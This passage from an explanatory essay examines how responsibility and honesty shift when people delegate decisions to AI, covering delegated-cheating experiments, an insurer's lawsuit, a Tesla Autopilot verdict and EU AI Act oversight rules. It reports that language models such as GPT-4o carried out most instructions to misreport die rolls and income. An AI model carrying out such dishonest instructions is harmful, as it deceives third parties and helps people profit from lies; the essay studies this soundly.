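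Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them. They instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through a choice of training data | About 50% |
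| Through a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The figures were nearly the same in a second study, in which 801 people could decide whether to use the program. About half of those offered it did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to vague instructions, which let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "if the die shows 1, report 6".

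The 15% figure may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy as a cheat. Their conclusions held when they looked at the size of the reported numbers instead, so this way of counting can't fully explain the contrast. It is harder to explain why a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules cheated. They had to state the lie as plainly as people who reported for themselves, and the researchers hadn't expected them to be less honest. Perhaps people find it easier to tell a machine to lie than to lie themselves, even when the instruction is explicit.

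These findings don't show that people cheat more through a machine than through another person. One experiment tested that by having 390 people write ordinary instructions for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two kinds of agent. In a similar experiment about taxes, people intended AI agents to declare 83% of their income and human agents 85%, a small but real difference.

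Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they would have earned more by obeying. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting reduced cheating most when the researchers added it at the end of the user's instructions, but someone has to write such a ban for each task.

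A manager who wants something dishonest done can ask a subordinate, but the subordinate might refuse or tell someone. A machine that follows instructions removes that obstacle. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence.

### Paying to share the responsibility

Some people will even accept a delay to involve an AI in a selfish choice. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman) describes an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code, though this made the experiment much longer. About 35% did this, and they gave significantly less than the others.

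The participants chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, but selfish people seem to have been less keen to do so. People who were generally considerate of others were more likely to involve it, as were people who held the AI more responsible for the outcome. Both results fit Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation that the AI made a selfish choice easier on the conscience.

People use human agents for this purpose as well. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which participants tended to choose agents who would donate the least, and donations fell. But in the paper's own results, delegating to artificial agents made people more prosocial. In a collective risk dilemma, everyone may lose money if the group contributes too little, so a selfish instruction can hurt the person who gives it. Delegation may do more harm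 when only an outsider loses.

Nyilasy and colleagues' participants took more responsibility when they worked with an AI, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman's seem to have used one to feel less responsible. Timing could explain the difference. The imaginary loan officers were answering for a mistake that an audit had already found, and blaming the software at that point may sound like a poor excuse. The people dividing money wanted to feel comfortable before they acted, and they had to convince only themselves.

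### An insurer's human reviewers

Organisations also have reasons to care how responsibility is divided. In 2023, for example, families of deceased patients sued the US health insurer UnitedHealth over a program called nH Predict. According to Killoran and Park, the families allege that the program denied follow-up care that doctors had approved. The families say UnitedHealth knew the program had an error rate of 90% and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still going on in April 2026.

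If the alleged error rate comes from denials that patients appealed, it describes a very small group who probably had stronger cases than most. The company's defence depends on how its reviewers worked. If they studied each case and often disagreed with the program, they made the decisions. If they had a minute for each case, or got into trouble for disagreeing, the program in effect made the decisions and the reviewers signed them. A court can check how long reviews took and how often reviewers overruled the program.

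Killoran and Park suggest that institutions should treat public blame of AI as a clue to what went wrong. If people complain that they don't understand a system, its designers may have explained it badly. If they say that it overruled them, the organisation using it may have given it too much authority. If they condemn what it did as immoral, the rules for its use may be at fault. This is sensible advice for someone reading complaints, and public blame is a good reason to start an investigation. But blame is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the experiments above show that an unusable manual mode or a more detailed description of the same system can change whom people blame.

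### The Tesla verdict

A Miami jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and a car much like the ones in Awad and colleagues' stories. In 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in use. As he bent down to look for a dropped phone, the car drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

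Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and left most of the responsibility with the driver, McGee. They awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

The split is what Awad and colleagues' results would predict when both the human and the machine fail. But it doesn't show that the jury was biased, because McGee wasn't watching the road. Tesla also received a large penalty despite its smaller share of the responsibility. Jurors can evidently blame the driver most and still punish the manufacturer severely, and a single blame rating can't capture both judgments.

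In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the Chamber and other business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, partly because they think it would force manufacturers to adopt non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If it does neither, they want it to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation.

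### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act is meant to ensure useful supervision before any harm occurs, whereas courts usually decide who was responsible afterwards. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to follow it and stop the system if necessary. They are also expected to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

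As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Article 14 rightly requires effective oversight and not merely the presence of a human, but it is difficult to show that the oversight works. Awareness of automation bias won't be enough by itself, since warning the students in Skitka's study about it did not reduce the number of events they missed. A stop button can also become like the manual mode that Arnestad and colleagues studied, which brings the overseer more blame without giving any real control.

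When a system identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Separate confirmation matters because second checkers in the inspection experiments tended to relax after seeing a reliable partner's findings.

### A reviewer who can't catch the errors

Matthias argued that human checking could not close the responsibility gap. One of his examples was a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist. He argued that if an expert could check every such machine, nobody would need the machine. This is too strong, because a machine can be useful by saving an expert's time. But an organisation that buys a machine to save time has a reason to keep the checking short, and rushed reviewers may miss most errors.

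Matthias holds that responsibility requires control. A reviewer who lacks the time or information to find an error doesn't control whether it gets through, so the case for blaming them is weak. Naming that person as responsible can even make things worse by giving the employer less reason to improve checking.

Suppose that a system makes 100 harmful mistakes a year, each of which causes a loss of $10,000. One hurried reviewer catches 20 of them. For another $250,000 a year, the company could hire enough staff to catch 60. The extra staff would prevent

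40 × $10,000 = $400,000

of harm a year. A company that has to compensate the victims would save money by hiring them. A company that can blame the reviewer and leave the victims unpaid would save $250,000 by doing nothing. These numbers are invented, but the incentive doesn't depend on them.

A named reviewer can still be useful, because someone who has to sign may refuse, as many of the human agents in Köbis and colleagues' experiments did when asked to cheat. The reviewer can also tell investigators how much time each case got and what happened to people who raised objections. This testimony mainly helps hold the managers who designed the job accountable.

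To decide how much responsibility a reviewer deserves, a court or regulator would need to know how many errors a competent person could have caught under the same conditions. Planting errors for reviewers to find can provide an estimate. It is fair to blame a reviewer who carelessly lets an obvious mistake through when reviewers catch most of the planted errors. But if managers know that nearly everyone misses them, the managers should answer for the next mistake, even if a reviewer signed the form.
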